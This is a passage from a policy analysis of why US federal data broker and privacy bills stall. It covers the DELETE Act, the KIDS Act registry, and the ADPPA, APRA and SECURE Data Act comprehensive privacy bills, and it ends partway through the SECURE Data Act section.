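# Why data broker and commercial surveillance laws stall in the United States, and what that suggests for AI restrictions

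## What data brokers do, and how American law treats them

Data brokers are companies that sell or license personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. They gather records of purchases, addresses, movements and web browsing, combine them into profiles, and sell these to advertisers, insurers, banks, police forces and other brokers. Most people have never heard of the companies that hold their profiles. Data brokerage is part of commercial surveillance, which is the collection, analysis and sale of data about people by any business, including social networks and supermarkets that deal with their customers directly.

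The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Since 2014 members of Congress have introduced many bills to regulate data brokers, but Congress has passed only narrow ones. States have done more. In *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*, Francis (2026) counted seven with laws written specifically for the industry: Vermont, California, Nevada, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut and New Jersey. The old dispute over federal and state power returned in 2025, when Congress took up proposals to stop states from regulating AI.

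### From a phone to a buyer

*Data Brokers* (2014), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is still the fullest official description of the trade. The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, legally compelled nine brokers to explain their sources, products and clients. The report predates much of the market in phone location data, but the trade still works in basically the same way. The report features a fictional consumer, Jane Doe, whose data might travel as follows.

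Jane buys a house, registers to vote and gets a boating license, and each step leaves a government record. Six of the nine brokers also took data directly from federal agencies, such as address changes from the Postal Service. A broker might also draw inferences from her purchases, such as an interest in technology from subscribing to *Wired* or brand loyalty from buying two Fords.

Her phone and car can also be sources of data about her. Many apps contain a software development kit, a block of code that can send data back to the company that wrote it. Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity in 2025, alleging that Arity paid app developers to include such code and used it to collect driving data and precise locations. By Francis's account of the complaint, the companies then licensed personal data from the developers to identify each driver, and used the results for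 insurance. In May 2026 California settled a similar case with General Motors for a record $12.75 million. Regulators alleged that the carmaker had sold brokers the names, locations and driving data of people who used its OnStar service.

Online advertising also exposes Jane's data. When she opens an app that carries advertisements, software typically auctions the space in the fraction of a second before the screen loads. The request for bids goes to many companies. It often includes the phone's advertising ID, a code that stays the same from app to app, and sometimes the phone's location. Losing bidders also receive this information, so a company can join the auctions mainly to collect it. In 2024, the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of doing this.

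The broker then decides which records belong to the same person. Some brokers require a close match of name and address. Others accept near misses, so they may add Jane Doe's interest in golf to the file of a "Jane Dae" at the same address. The broker then sorts each person into segments, or marketing categories. One of the nine companies, Acxiom, had over 3,000 segments for nearly every American consumer. Some labels were harmless ("Dog Owner"), while others pointed to health ("Diabetes Interest") or to age and poverty ("Rural Everlasting"). Seven of the nine brokers also supplied data to each other, and the FTC concluded that it would be virtually impossible for a consumer to trace the source of a given fact.

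Suppose a clothing retailer wants to reach women in Jane's zip code whom the broker has labeled "Sophisticated Shopper". The broker compares its list with the registered users of a social media site and finds her account. When she next logs in, the broker places a cookie, a small identifying file, on her browser, and the retailer can then show her advertisements on other websites. An insurer could use the same kind of profile to judge risk. The FTC's example was a segment called "Biker Enthusiasts", which might get someone a discount at a motorcycle dealership but lead an insurer to consider them a higher risk.

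Four of the nine companies sold products for checking identity or detecting fraud, which brought in about $177 million in 2012. A lender might use one to check whether the Social Security number on a loan application has recently appeared with many different addresses, a sign of fraud. Three companies ran people-search sites, which brought in a little over $52 million. An old classmate or a stalker can use these sites to look up someone's address.

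Government agencies also buy personal data. In a presentation to California's privacy agency, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) noted that FBI Director Kash Patel told lawmakers in March that the Justice Department buys commercially available information for law enforcement. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, reported that Customs and Border Protection bought Americans' data through the online advertising industry.

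More recently, Senator Maggie Hassan's staff questioned five registered brokers whose websites contained code that hid opt-out pages from search results (Joint Economic Committee Minority, *Opt-Out Obstacles*, 2026). Four removed the code or replaced the page. The fifth, Findem, did not reply, and its own disclosures showed that it had left 80 percent of privacy requests unprocessed in 2024, citing insufficient data.

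Hassan's staff also estimated that four large breaches at data brokers had cost consumers $20.9 billion through identity theft. That figure deserves caution. It is based on about 650 million exposed records in a country of some 340 million people, so it counts many people more than once. The staff also assumed that around 30 percent of victims suffered identity theft in the first year. They took that share from a survey of people who experienced fraud in the same year as a breach notice, but the breach may not have caused the fraud.

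Defenders of the industry object to treating all data brokers alike. *Data Brokers and Proportionate Regulation* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, points to companies that stop fraud or widen access to credit, while accepting that others enable stalking. Francis describes a roundtable of participants from industry, advocacy groups and universities. They agreed most readily about harm that one individual does to another with purchased data, less about government use, and least about whether advertising and other commercial uses cause tangible harm. A bill that reaches advertising or police purchases therefore starts with less agreement than a bill about stalkers.

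### The existing laws, and how a broker falls between them

Congress has regulated personal data sector by sector. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) governs consumer reporting agencies, which assemble information about people for use in decisions on credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. These agencies may release reports only for purposes listed in the statute, which do not include marketing, and people can see their files and dispute errors. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to send customers privacy notices and let them refuse some sharing with outside companies. Kraczon and Sherman (2025) argue in *Unbridled and Underregulated* that long notices and broad exceptions leave customers little real protection.

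Other statutes are narrower still:

- Federal health privacy rules, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), bind health care providers, health insurers and the firms that work for them.
- The Driver's Privacy Protection Act restricts the release and resale of personal details from state motor vehicle records, with exceptions that include insurance and law enforcement.
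- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13.

Section 5 of the FTC Act supplements all of these with a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Between 2022 and 2024 the FTC used it against five companies that dealt in location data, and the resulting orders restrict sales of data about visits to places such as clinics and houses of worship. But the agency must build each case separately, and an order binds only the company that receives it. Its suit against the broker Kochava took four years to settle.

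Suppose that Jane, an adult, records her blood sugar in a phone app, and the app's maker sells that fact to a broker, who sells it to an advertiser. HIPAA does not apply if the app's maker is independent of her doctor and insurer. The laws on banks, driver records and children do not apply either. Kraczon and Sherman explain that the credit reporting law, the FCRA, covers a company that sells app data for credit decisions but may not cover one that sells the same data purely for advertising. That leaves the FTC, if it can show that someone deceived Jane or treated her unfairly, and whatever law her state has passed. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers eye response as data brokers target married sophisticates and rural everlasting* (2023), the researcher Joanne Kim says that health apps and makers of wearable devices can usually sell such data legally without the user's knowledge.

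The gap can extend into state law. Nearly 20 states have general privacy laws. According to Kraczon and Sherman, all of these laws exempt data that the FCRA covers, and all have some exemption for financial institutions or their data. Equifax, a credit bureau that also advertises more than 695 million employment records, benefits from exemptions that legislators may have written with only credit reports in mind.

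Brokers argue that Congress has already done enough. According to *Mounting Focus on Data Brokers* (2023), a law firm's briefing, they say the credit, banking and consumer protection statutes, together with the new state laws, can deal with any harm. The FTC disagreed in 2014 and asked Congress to act. An industry group had promised self-regulation in 1997 but dissolved four years later. The commission recommended a central website where marketing brokers would identify themselves, along with rights for people to see their data and stop its use in marketing. For fraud checks, it proposed that a company that turned a customer away should have to name the broker whose data it had relied on.

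### The terms that lawmakers fight over

*Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces state law. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives HIPAA's privacy rules as an example of a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed. The federal cigarette labeling law is a ceiling, which shuts states out. Statutes often mix the two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws* surveyed twelve federal laws and found, for instance, that the FCRA displaces state rules only on particular subjects. A ceiling gives companies that operate nationally one set of rules, but it can override part of a strong law that a state already has.

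A *private right of action* lets a person sue a company for breaking a law without waiting for a government agency. New Jersey's Daniel's Law includes one. It lets judges, police officers and their families demand that businesses stop disclosing their home addresses. After a 2023 amendment allowed people to assign their claims to third parties, the law became a major source of class actions. Businesses fear litigation on that scale. Supporters of private rights of action say agencies have too few staff to enforce a privacy law alone.

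An *opt-out* rule lets a company use data until the person objects, while an *opt-in* rule requires the person's agreement first. Opting out works badly with brokers because a person has to find hundreds of unfamiliar companies and contact each one. *Data minimization* puts the burden on the company by limiting it to the data it needs for a stated or permitted purpose. Maryland's privacy law, for example, restricts collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer requested.

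A *registry* is a public list that brokers must join, often disclosing facts about what they sell. Six of the seven states with broker laws require registration; Nevada does not. Who must register depends on how each state defines a broker. Suppose a store where Jane once bought shoes tracks her on unrelated websites and sells what it learns. In Oregon she counts as a customer, so the store is not a broker of her data. In California it can be, because she was not dealing with the store when it collected the data. New Jersey charges up to $1.5 million a year to register, while Francis found fees between $100 and $6,000 in the other states.

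### Where a bill can stop

Both chambers of Congress must pass a bill in identical words within the same two-year Congress before it goes to the president. Otherwise the bill expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it to try again.

New bills go first to a committee. Consumer privacy bills usually go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee, and bills about police purchases to the Judiciary Committees. The chair decides whether to take a bill up, and most bills get no further. The rest go to a *markup*, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair can cancel the markup if they expect trouble.

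A bill that clears committee in the House may still not get a floor vote, because the Speaker and the majority's leaders control the schedule. In 2022 a broad privacy bill had cleared committee when California officials lobbied against its effect on their state's law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* describes how Speaker Nancy Pelosi took their side.

In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a contested bill nearly always needs support from both parties. Senators pass many less contentious bills by *unanimous consent*, with no debate or recorded vote, but a single objection blocks this. The majority leader must then spend scarce floor time on the bill or drop it. If the House and Senate pass different versions, they have to agree on one text, in a conference committee or through less formal negotiation, and they can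 drop a provision that one chamber approved.

Sponsors can avoid several of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill. Congress enacts a defense authorization act every year, and a measure attached to it needs no floor time of its own. The 60-vote rule still applies, but an opponent in the Senate would have to hold up the whole package to stop one part. But a few leaders and committee chairs settle the final contents in private, and they have reason to leave out anything that might endanger the rest.

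The table gives the main cases in order of date.

| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act | Died in Senate committee |
| May 2018 | Vermont's data broker law | Became law; first state registry |
| July 2022 | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) | Cleared House committee; no floor vote |
| August 2022 | FTC commercial surveillance rule | FTC sought comments; no final rule |
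| December 2022 | Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, protecting federal judges | Became law inside the defense bill |
| October 2023 | California's Delete Act | Became law; deletion system opened January 2026 |
| April 2024 | Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate |
| April 2024 | Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act | Became law inside a foreign aid package |
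| June 2024 | American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) | House committee canceled its markup |
| June 2024 | Vermont's broader privacy bill | Governor vetoed it; override failed |
| May 2025 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) data broker rule | Bureau withdrew its December 2024 proposal |
| 2026 | KIDS Act and SECURE Data Act | Bills of the Congress that ends January 3, 2027 |

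## Federal bills aimed at data brokers, from 2014 to the KIDS Act of 2026

In February 2014, Senators John D. Rockefeller IV of West Virginia and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, introduced the Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act (S. 2025). The bill was still pending in May, when the FTC asked Congress to regulate data brokers. The bill defined a data broker as any company that collects personal information about people who are not its customers or employees in order to sell it. Brokers would have had to keep their files accurate, let people see and correct them, and let people opt out of the sale of their data for marketing. The bill would also have banned collecting data by deception and provided for an FTC website where people could look up brokers.

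Rockefeller chaired the Commerce Committee, which received the bill, and its staff had spent more than a year investigating the industry. At a hearing in December 2013, the Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, and the credit bureau Experian defended self-regulation and the benefits of marketing data. The committee never voted on the bill, despite its chair's support. Rockefeller retired at the end of that Congress, and Republicans took control of the Senate. Markey introduced new versions in 2015 and in September 2017, days after Equifax disclosed a breach that exposed the data of more than 140 million people. Neither got a committee vote.

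The Data Broker List Act of 2019 (S. 2342) would have required much less of brokers than Markey's bill. Its sponsors, Michigan Democrat Gary Peters and Arizona Republican Martha McSally, modeled it on a law Vermont had passed the year before. It would have required brokers to register with the FTC every year and protect the data they held, and barred them from acquiring data by fraud or for purposes such as stalking. It would not have given people the right to see or delete their data. Unlike Markey's bill, it had a Republican sponsor, but it also expired in the Commerce Committee.

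### The DELETE Act

The next bill was also bipartisan, but it went well beyond a list. Senators Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the DELETE Act in February 2022, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House. They reintroduced it in 2023. In April 2025, Cassidy, Ossoff and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the current version, S. 1287, the U.S. Senate's *Data Elimination and Limiting Extensive Tracking and Exchange Act* (2025).

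The bill defines a broker as an entity that knowingly obtains personal information about someone with whom it has no direct relationship, and then sells it or uses it to perform a service for someone else. A direct relationship means the person is a current customer, bought something in the past 18 months or made an inquiry in the past 90 days. If Jane Doe last bought shoes from a store two years ago, and the store is still collecting and selling data about her, it could count as a broker. Personal information includes inferences. *Data Broker Registries in Bills* (Sherman, 2023), a comparison of two federal proposals, describes that breadth as one of the bill's main strengths, because brokers get much of their information by inference.

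The system would work in four steps.

1. **Registration.** Brokers would register with the FTC within 18 months of enactment and every year after that. They would report what types of data they hold, where the data come from, whether people can opt out, and whether they check the identity and purposes of buyers. The FTC would publish the answers, apart from trade secrets. Sherman points out that most brokers guard the names of their sources closely.
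2. **One request.** Jane would go to a free FTC website and enter her email address, phone number, home address and any other identifiers the agency asked for. The system would then add a string of extra characters, a "salt", to each identifier and run the result through a hash function, which turns it into a code that is impractical to reverse. The FTC would keep a separate list of codes for each type of identifier.
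3. **Deletion.** At least once every 31 days, each broker would convert the identifiers in its own files in the same way and look for matches. It would then have 31 days to delete everything it held on Jane and report to the FTC how many records it had removed. Her data could therefore stay on sale for about two months after her request.
4. **A do-not-track list.** Unless Jane chose otherwise, brokers would also have to stop collecting data about her. Before gathering data tied to a phone number, for example, a broker could check whether the number was on the list. The 2022 version had a separate list for this purpose, and the 2025 version uses the same codes for both jobs.

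Hashing would let the FTC have people's records erased without sending hundreds of companies a list of their names and addresses. But deletion would require an exact match, even though brokers can accept near matches when they build a profile. If a broker has only an old email address for Jane, its code will not match hers, and the broker will keep her file. Every registered broker also receives the salt, and there are few enough possible phone numbers that a determined broker could hash them all and learn which ones were on the list.

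An independent auditor would check each broker's compliance every three years, and the FTC would enforce the law. The bill sets a minimum federal standard, and the FTC would decide which state laws protect people more. Brokers would pay for access to the system, but no broker's fee could exceed 1 percent of the expected cost of running it, so at least 100 brokers would have to pay for fees to cover the full cost.

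Privacy advocates can fairly object that the bill leaves the burden on consumers. Jane still has to learn that the website exists and use it, and brokers may sell the data of everyone who does not. A data minimization rule would protect people who never fill in a form. The bill also does not cover companies that collect data from their own users, so a weather app could keep selling its customers' locations to marketers without registering. Sherman notes that the bill does not ban the sale of any type of data, even health or location data. He also criticizes the second 31-day period as arbitrary and wants the FTC to notify brokers as soon as a request comes in.

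Supporters reply that making one request is much better than making hundreds. The request also reaches brokers Jane has never heard of and continues to apply to data they collect later. The system's value depends on how many people use it, so supporters have reason to watch the results from California, where a similar system opened in January 2026.

Industry's main objection is that deletion could make fraud harder to detect. Lenders that check loan applications against a broker's records need those records to be complete, and a thief might request deletion to hide a trail. Advertising and consumer data trade groups made this argument against California's bill in 2023. The federal bill never reached a markup, so opponents had less reason to put their objections to it on the record.

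Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company that deals in personal data solely to verify identities or prevent fraud is not a data broker. Neither is one that solely acts as a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA, publishes news or provides directory assistance. A company with several lines of business would have to register, but it could keep the data it needed for the exempt ones if it used that data for nothing else. Equifax, for example, could keep someone's credit file but would have to delete their marketing profile. These exemptions are narrower than those in many state privacy laws, which can cover a whole financial company.

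However, brokers could overuse the exemption. A broker could claim that it needed nearly all of Jane's file to detect fraud, and it would make that judgment long before an auditor or the FTC reviewed it. The objection about fraud is therefore weaker than it sounds, and the risk of overuse deserves at least as much attention.

The 2022 and 2023 versions expired in committee. The Senate referred S. 1287 to the Commerce Committee on April 3, 2025. The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it first.

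### How a registry got into a children's bill

None of these bills reached the floor of either chamber. A proposal for a data broker registry did in June 2026, as a small part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). The bill combined 12 measures on subjects such as parental controls, online games and AI chatbots. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had introduced it in March, and the committee approved it that month with only Republican votes.

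Democrats on the committee objected mainly that the bill would preempt too many state laws without putting a strong enough federal standard in their place. The committee had also put off a separate bill on children's privacy. On June 22 Guthrie and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a deal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that the deal added privacy protections for minors and a data broker registry, and changed the preemption clause to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

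Pallone got data minimization for minors, a ban on advertising aimed at them individually, the registry and the floor, but accepted a bill without a "duty of care", a general legal obligation on platforms to design their services with reasonable care for children's safety. Guthrie kept most of his package and gained Democratic votes, but lost the single national standard that companies usually want in return for a federal law.

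The federal floor matters most for states that already have their own rules. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) displaces state laws only where they conflict with the act. It also protects state laws that give minors greater protection, along with state law on contracts, torts and product liability. Protecting those last three areas matters because parents who are suing social media companies rely on state law, while the federal bill relies on the FTC and state attorneys general for enforcement. In debate, Pallone called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling" and said the clause was meant to let such lawsuits continue. Courts sometimes consult such statements when interpreting an unclear law.

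Companies could still argue over what counts as a conflict. *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), from Congress's research agency, the Congressional Research Service, says courts usually find a conflict if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the purposes of the federal one. Its example is a state law that forbids gaming platforms from limiting users' spending, which would probably be preempted. A state law that gave parents more controls than the federal act requires could well survive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described the clause as "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

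### The vote of June 29

Guthrie brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for measures with broad support. It limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, but requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. According to the Congressional Record, the bill passed 267 to 117, with 47 members not voting. It received 11 more votes than the 256 it needed.

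The bargain mattered because the bill needed Democratic votes to reach two-thirds. Republicans voted 162 to 32 for it and Democrats 104 to 85, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026). One more yes vote appears in neither party's total. If Guthrie had brought up a purely Republican bill and all 194 Republicans voting that evening had supported it, he would have been 62 votes short of two-thirds. Even under the ordinary rules, which require a simple majority, he would have had only one vote more than the 193 he needed.

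Trahan, who had sponsored the DELETE Act in the House, urged members to vote yes. She admitted that the bill was not everything she wanted, but said, "I refuse to tell families to wait for a better political moment". Kim Schrier of Washington, a Democrat and pediatrician who also spoke for the bill, said she was still calling for a duty of care. Speakers from both parties spoke mostly about addiction, exploitation and grieving parents, and mentioned brokers only briefly. Pallone described the registry as a first step toward ending the sale of children's data.

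### Who would have to register

The federal data broker registry in the House-passed text (Title VI, Subtitle B) covers a company only if it sells or otherwise provides, for something of value, the personal data of a person it *knows* to be under 18 and from whom it did not collect the data directly. A broker that sells data only about adults would not have to register, nor would one that holds a minor's data without passing it on. Two articles describe the registry more broadly. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) mentions a federal registry of data brokers without stating any limit, and Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Childrens Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* refers to brokers who hold minors' data.

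The word "knows" narrows the registry further, because for brokers it means actual knowledge or willful disregard. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to find willful disregard only if the company believed the person was very probably a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Most of the other main parts of the bill are stricter and also hold a company responsible if it *should have known*.

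A broker that sells a list of drivers aged 16 and 17 plainly knows their age and would have to register. Another broker might sell the locations of phones that spend every weekday in a high school without ever checking who owns them. The stricter test would probably cover it, because a reasonably careful company would work out that most of the owners were teenagers. Under the test for brokers, the FTC would have to prove what the company believed and that it had avoided learning more. The rule gives brokers a reason not to record ages, though it might also lead some of them to drop known minors from their files, which would benefit those minors.

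The definition of personal data also limits the registry. It comes from the children's online privacy law and covers information collected online, so it may not cover a mailing list compiled from paper forms at a sports club. Companies that process data for a government agency, at its direction and with data it supplies, count as service providers and are exempt for that work. There are also exceptions for news publishers and for companies whose product is something other than personal data. Credit bureaus have no exemption of their own.

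The table compares the registry with the DELETE Act.

| | DELETE Act (S. 1287) | KIDS Act registry (H.R. 7757) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Everyone's | Known minors' |
| What brokers disclose | Types and sources of data, opt-out methods, any checks on buyers | Categories of data sold, whether they check buyers, breaches reported in the past year |
| Deletion by brokers | One request reaches all registered brokers | None |
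| Yearly fee | At most 1 percent of the system's cost | At least $22,500 |
| Enforcement | FTC | FTC and state attorneys general |
| State law | Stricter laws survive, as judged by the FTC | Stricter laws survive |

Under the KIDS Act, parents could therefore learn which brokers sell minors' data, but not where the brokers got it, and the Act would give them no way to make a broker stop. A registered broker would still have to join any state registry that covers it. The federal fee is far above what most states charge, though well below New Jersey's maximum, and it could deter a small broker more than the publicity would.

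The limits on data use are in another part of the package, COPPA 2.0, which updates the children's online privacy law. Websites and apps could collect a minor's data only where this fitted the service the minor was using or the law allowed it, and they could not use the data for individually targeted advertising. Parents of children under 14, and teenagers themselves, could demand deletion. These rules could reduce the data that reaches brokers, and would probably affect the trade in minors' data more than the registry would. But they would not remove data that brokers already hold, and they would not protect adults such as Jane.

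Even so, the House had passed a registry, and no earlier broker bill had gotten one that far. Supporters got it through by limiting it to a group that nearly everyone in Congress wants to protect and including it in a much larger deal. The public debate was about social media companies, so the vote did little to show how much influence brokers had or whether their opposition had weakened.

### The Senate

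The Senate's objections concern the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a version of which is in the House package, and have little to do with data brokers. The Senate's KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care when designing features to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a list of harms, which, according to Tech Policy Press, omits several mental health harms that the Senate includes.

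The difference could decide lawsuits. Under a duty of care, a jury might find that a platform's endless feed was carelessly designed, whatever the company's written policies. Under the House bill, the company could point to those policies as evidence of compliance. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors KOSA in the Senate, opposed the House version, as did the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that the House bill would shield companies already defending themselves in court.

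Pallone's answer was a federal floor, which would leave states free to impose their own duty of care. That would protect people in states that pass one but would not give the senators the national standard they want.

Free speech groups object from the other side. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said that the First Amendment does not let the government redesign the places where people communicate. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that to avoid liability, platforms would have to collect more information about everyone's age, perhaps from passports or facial scans. Moving the House bill toward the Senate's would please the parents' groups that want a duty of care but strengthen these objections.

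By August the two chambers had separate bills. The Senate had already passed its own version of COPPA 2.0. On August 5 the Commerce Committee unanimously sent KOSA to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that KOSA was one of four child safety measures the committee advanced that day and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

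The Senate counterparts that the Congressional Research Service names cover online safety, age checks for pornography sites and children's privacy, but not data brokers. Negotiators could therefore settle the dispute over the duty of care and drop the registry without many people noticing. The SECURE Data Act, the year's comprehensive privacy bill, is also pending and includes another registry.

Senators are trying the usual way around such an impasse, which is to attach legislation to a must-pass bill. In mid-November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill contained a child safety measure other than the KIDS Act. That measure, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue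 platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The KIDS Act still needs the Senate's approval, and if the chambers do not agree on a text by January 3, 2027, the bill and its proposed registry will expire.

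## Comprehensive privacy bills: ADPPA in 2022, APRA in 2024 and the SECURE Data Act in 2026

A comprehensive privacy bill sets rules for nearly every sizable company that handles personal data, not only data brokers. Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee have written one in each of the last three election years: the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) in 2022, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) in 2024 and the SECURE Data Act in 2026. All three included a federal registry of brokers, and none has reached the floor of either chamber. The main obstacles were members' disagreements over which state laws the federal one would displace and whether people could sue, rather than the registry.

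| | ADPPA | APRA | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Only data needed for a product or service the person requested, or for a listed purpose | Same approach | Only data needed for purposes the company has disclosed |
| Brokers | FTC registry; one request tells all registered brokers to delete data and stop collecting it | FTC registry; one request tells all registered brokers to stop collecting | FTC registry; a separate request to each broker |
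| State laws | Displaces those on the same subjects, with listed exceptions | Same approach | Displaces any that relate to the act, with no exceptions |
| Private suits | Yes, with limits, starting two years after the law takes effect | Yes, with limits, but without the two-year wait | None |
| Enforcement | FTC, state officials and individuals | FTC, state officials and individuals | FTC and state attorneys general, after a 45-day chance to fix the problem |

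### ADPPA: a 53 to 2 vote, then nothing

ADPPA (H.R. 8152) came out of talks among the "four corners", the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate commerce committees. They were trying to end a stalemate of more than two years, according to *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation* (Kerry, 2026). Three of the four agreed on a bill in June 2022: Pallone, who then chaired the House committee; Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, its senior Republican; and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate committee. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, did not agree to it.

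The bill's central rule, data minimization, let a company collect, use or share personal data only as needed for something the person had asked for, or for a listed purpose such as security. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, has said that she doesn't expect a flashlight app to collect her location, and that she expects a weather app to collect it but not to sell it to a dozen brokers. The rule would have cut the supply of data to brokers.

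ADPPA's sponsors compromised on the two hardest questions, whether to override state laws and whether to let people sue. The bill would have overridden state privacy laws on the subjects it covered, with exceptions that included Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans and Californians' right to sue over data breaches. People could have sued companies starting two years after the law took effect, but only after notifying the FTC and their state's attorney general, either of whom could have joined the case.

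The House committee approved the bill on July 20 by 53 votes to 2. California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán voted against it.

California objected to the ceiling. Its voters had strengthened the state's privacy law by ballot in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it, and the ceiling would have stopped them from going further. The sponsors tried to accommodate the state by letting the new agency enforce the federal law as well, but the agency and Governor Gavin Newsom still opposed the bill. Supporters replied that ADPPA's limits on collection were stronger than those in California's law, which relied more on companies' disclosures to consumers. That was a fair answer about the law as it stood in 2022, but it did not address the state's freedom to respond to problems nobody had foreseen.

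Pelosi sided with California. On September 1 she praised the committee's work but said that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as the state's law. A coalition of 48 groups working on privacy, civil rights and related causes had asked her to hold a vote, but she never did. Kerry reports that influential California representatives told him they would have defied her in a floor vote, and given the committee vote, the bill would probably have passed.

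Cantwell objected instead to the enforcement provisions, which she thought had too many loopholes. She wanted people to be able to sue sooner and with fewer obstacles, including the arbitration clauses in companies' terms of service. Her own 2019 bill would have let people sue immediately and left stronger state laws in place. Many privacy groups thought ADPPA was good enough, so Cantwell, the committee chair, was asking for more on enforcement than they were.

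Pelosi's decision kept the bill off the House floor, and accounts of its failure usually stress her role. But if the House had passed it, the bill would have gone to a Senate committee whose chair, Maria Cantwell, opposed it, in the last months of a Congress. A large House majority might have persuaded Cantwell, but it is at least as likely that the bill would have stalled there too.

Politico reported in August 2022 that several data brokers, including LexisNexis's parent company, RELX, had increased their lobbying spending in the second quarter, when the sponsors released the bill. The brokers wanted exemptions that would let them keep supplying data for police investigations and fraud checks. They had some reason to worry, because a minimization rule depends on what a person has requested, and people don't ask brokers to keep files on them for the police.

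The increase in lobbying spending is weak evidence that brokers stopped ADPPA. Federal disclosure reports give a company's total for the quarter without dividing it among bills, so some of the increase may have gone to other matters. The committee approved the bill almost unanimously after the quarter ended, so if brokers were trying to block it there, they failed. The opposition that kept it from a floor vote came from officials who wanted a stricter law.

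### APRA: the bill that lost both parties

Republicans won the House in the 2022 elections, and McMorris Rodgers became chair of the committee. In April 2024 she and Cantwell surprised their colleagues with a joint draft of APRA. Cantwell accepted a federal law that displaced most state privacy laws, and McMorris Rodgers accepted private suits on terms closer to Cantwell's. The draft dropped ADPPA's two-year wait before private suits and barred companies from using arbitration clauses to block claims of substantial harm. Unlike ADPPA, APRA started with the Senate chair's support, but only two of the four party leaders on the House and Senate committees backed it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had replaced Wicker as the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed the private suits.

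A revised version in May added the children's privacy rules of COPPA 2.0, and a subcommittee approved the bill on May 23. In June, McMorris Rodgers prepared a substitute for the full committee that removed two protections. One was a civil rights section that barred companies from using personal data to discriminate, as when a retailer uses a broker's segments to keep a discount from customers of one race. The other required companies to assess their algorithms for harm.

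She dropped the civil rights section because some Republicans objected to it. A similar section in ADPPA had helped build the coalition of 48 groups. More than 50 civil society groups asked the committee to postpone its markup until the chair restored both protections. Many of the groups withdrew their support, and so did Democrats.

The change did not persuade the Republican leaders either. Kerry writes that Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the markup, and that Guthrie, who would succeed her as chair, reportedly opposed the bill too. Word spread that the leadership would not bring the bill to the floor. McMorris Rodgers canceled the markup on the morning it was scheduled, June 27. She retired at the end of that Congress.

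McMorris Rodgers may have had no good option on the civil rights section. Removing it looks like a mistake because it lost the bill its Democratic support without ending the Republican opposition. Keeping it would have preserved the coalition but left the Speaker against her, and by then the provision for private lawsuits had already turned Cruz against the bill.

### The SECURE Data Act: what people could ask for

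In February 2025, Guthrie set up a working group made up only of Republicans, which wrote a new bill instead of revising the old ones. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led the group, introduced H.R. 8413, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), on April 21, 2026. It applies to companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, and to companies that handle data on 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it.

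Jane could ask a company for a copy of her data, have errors corrected and have the data deleted. She could also opt out of three things:

- advertising based on her activity across unrelated websites and apps;
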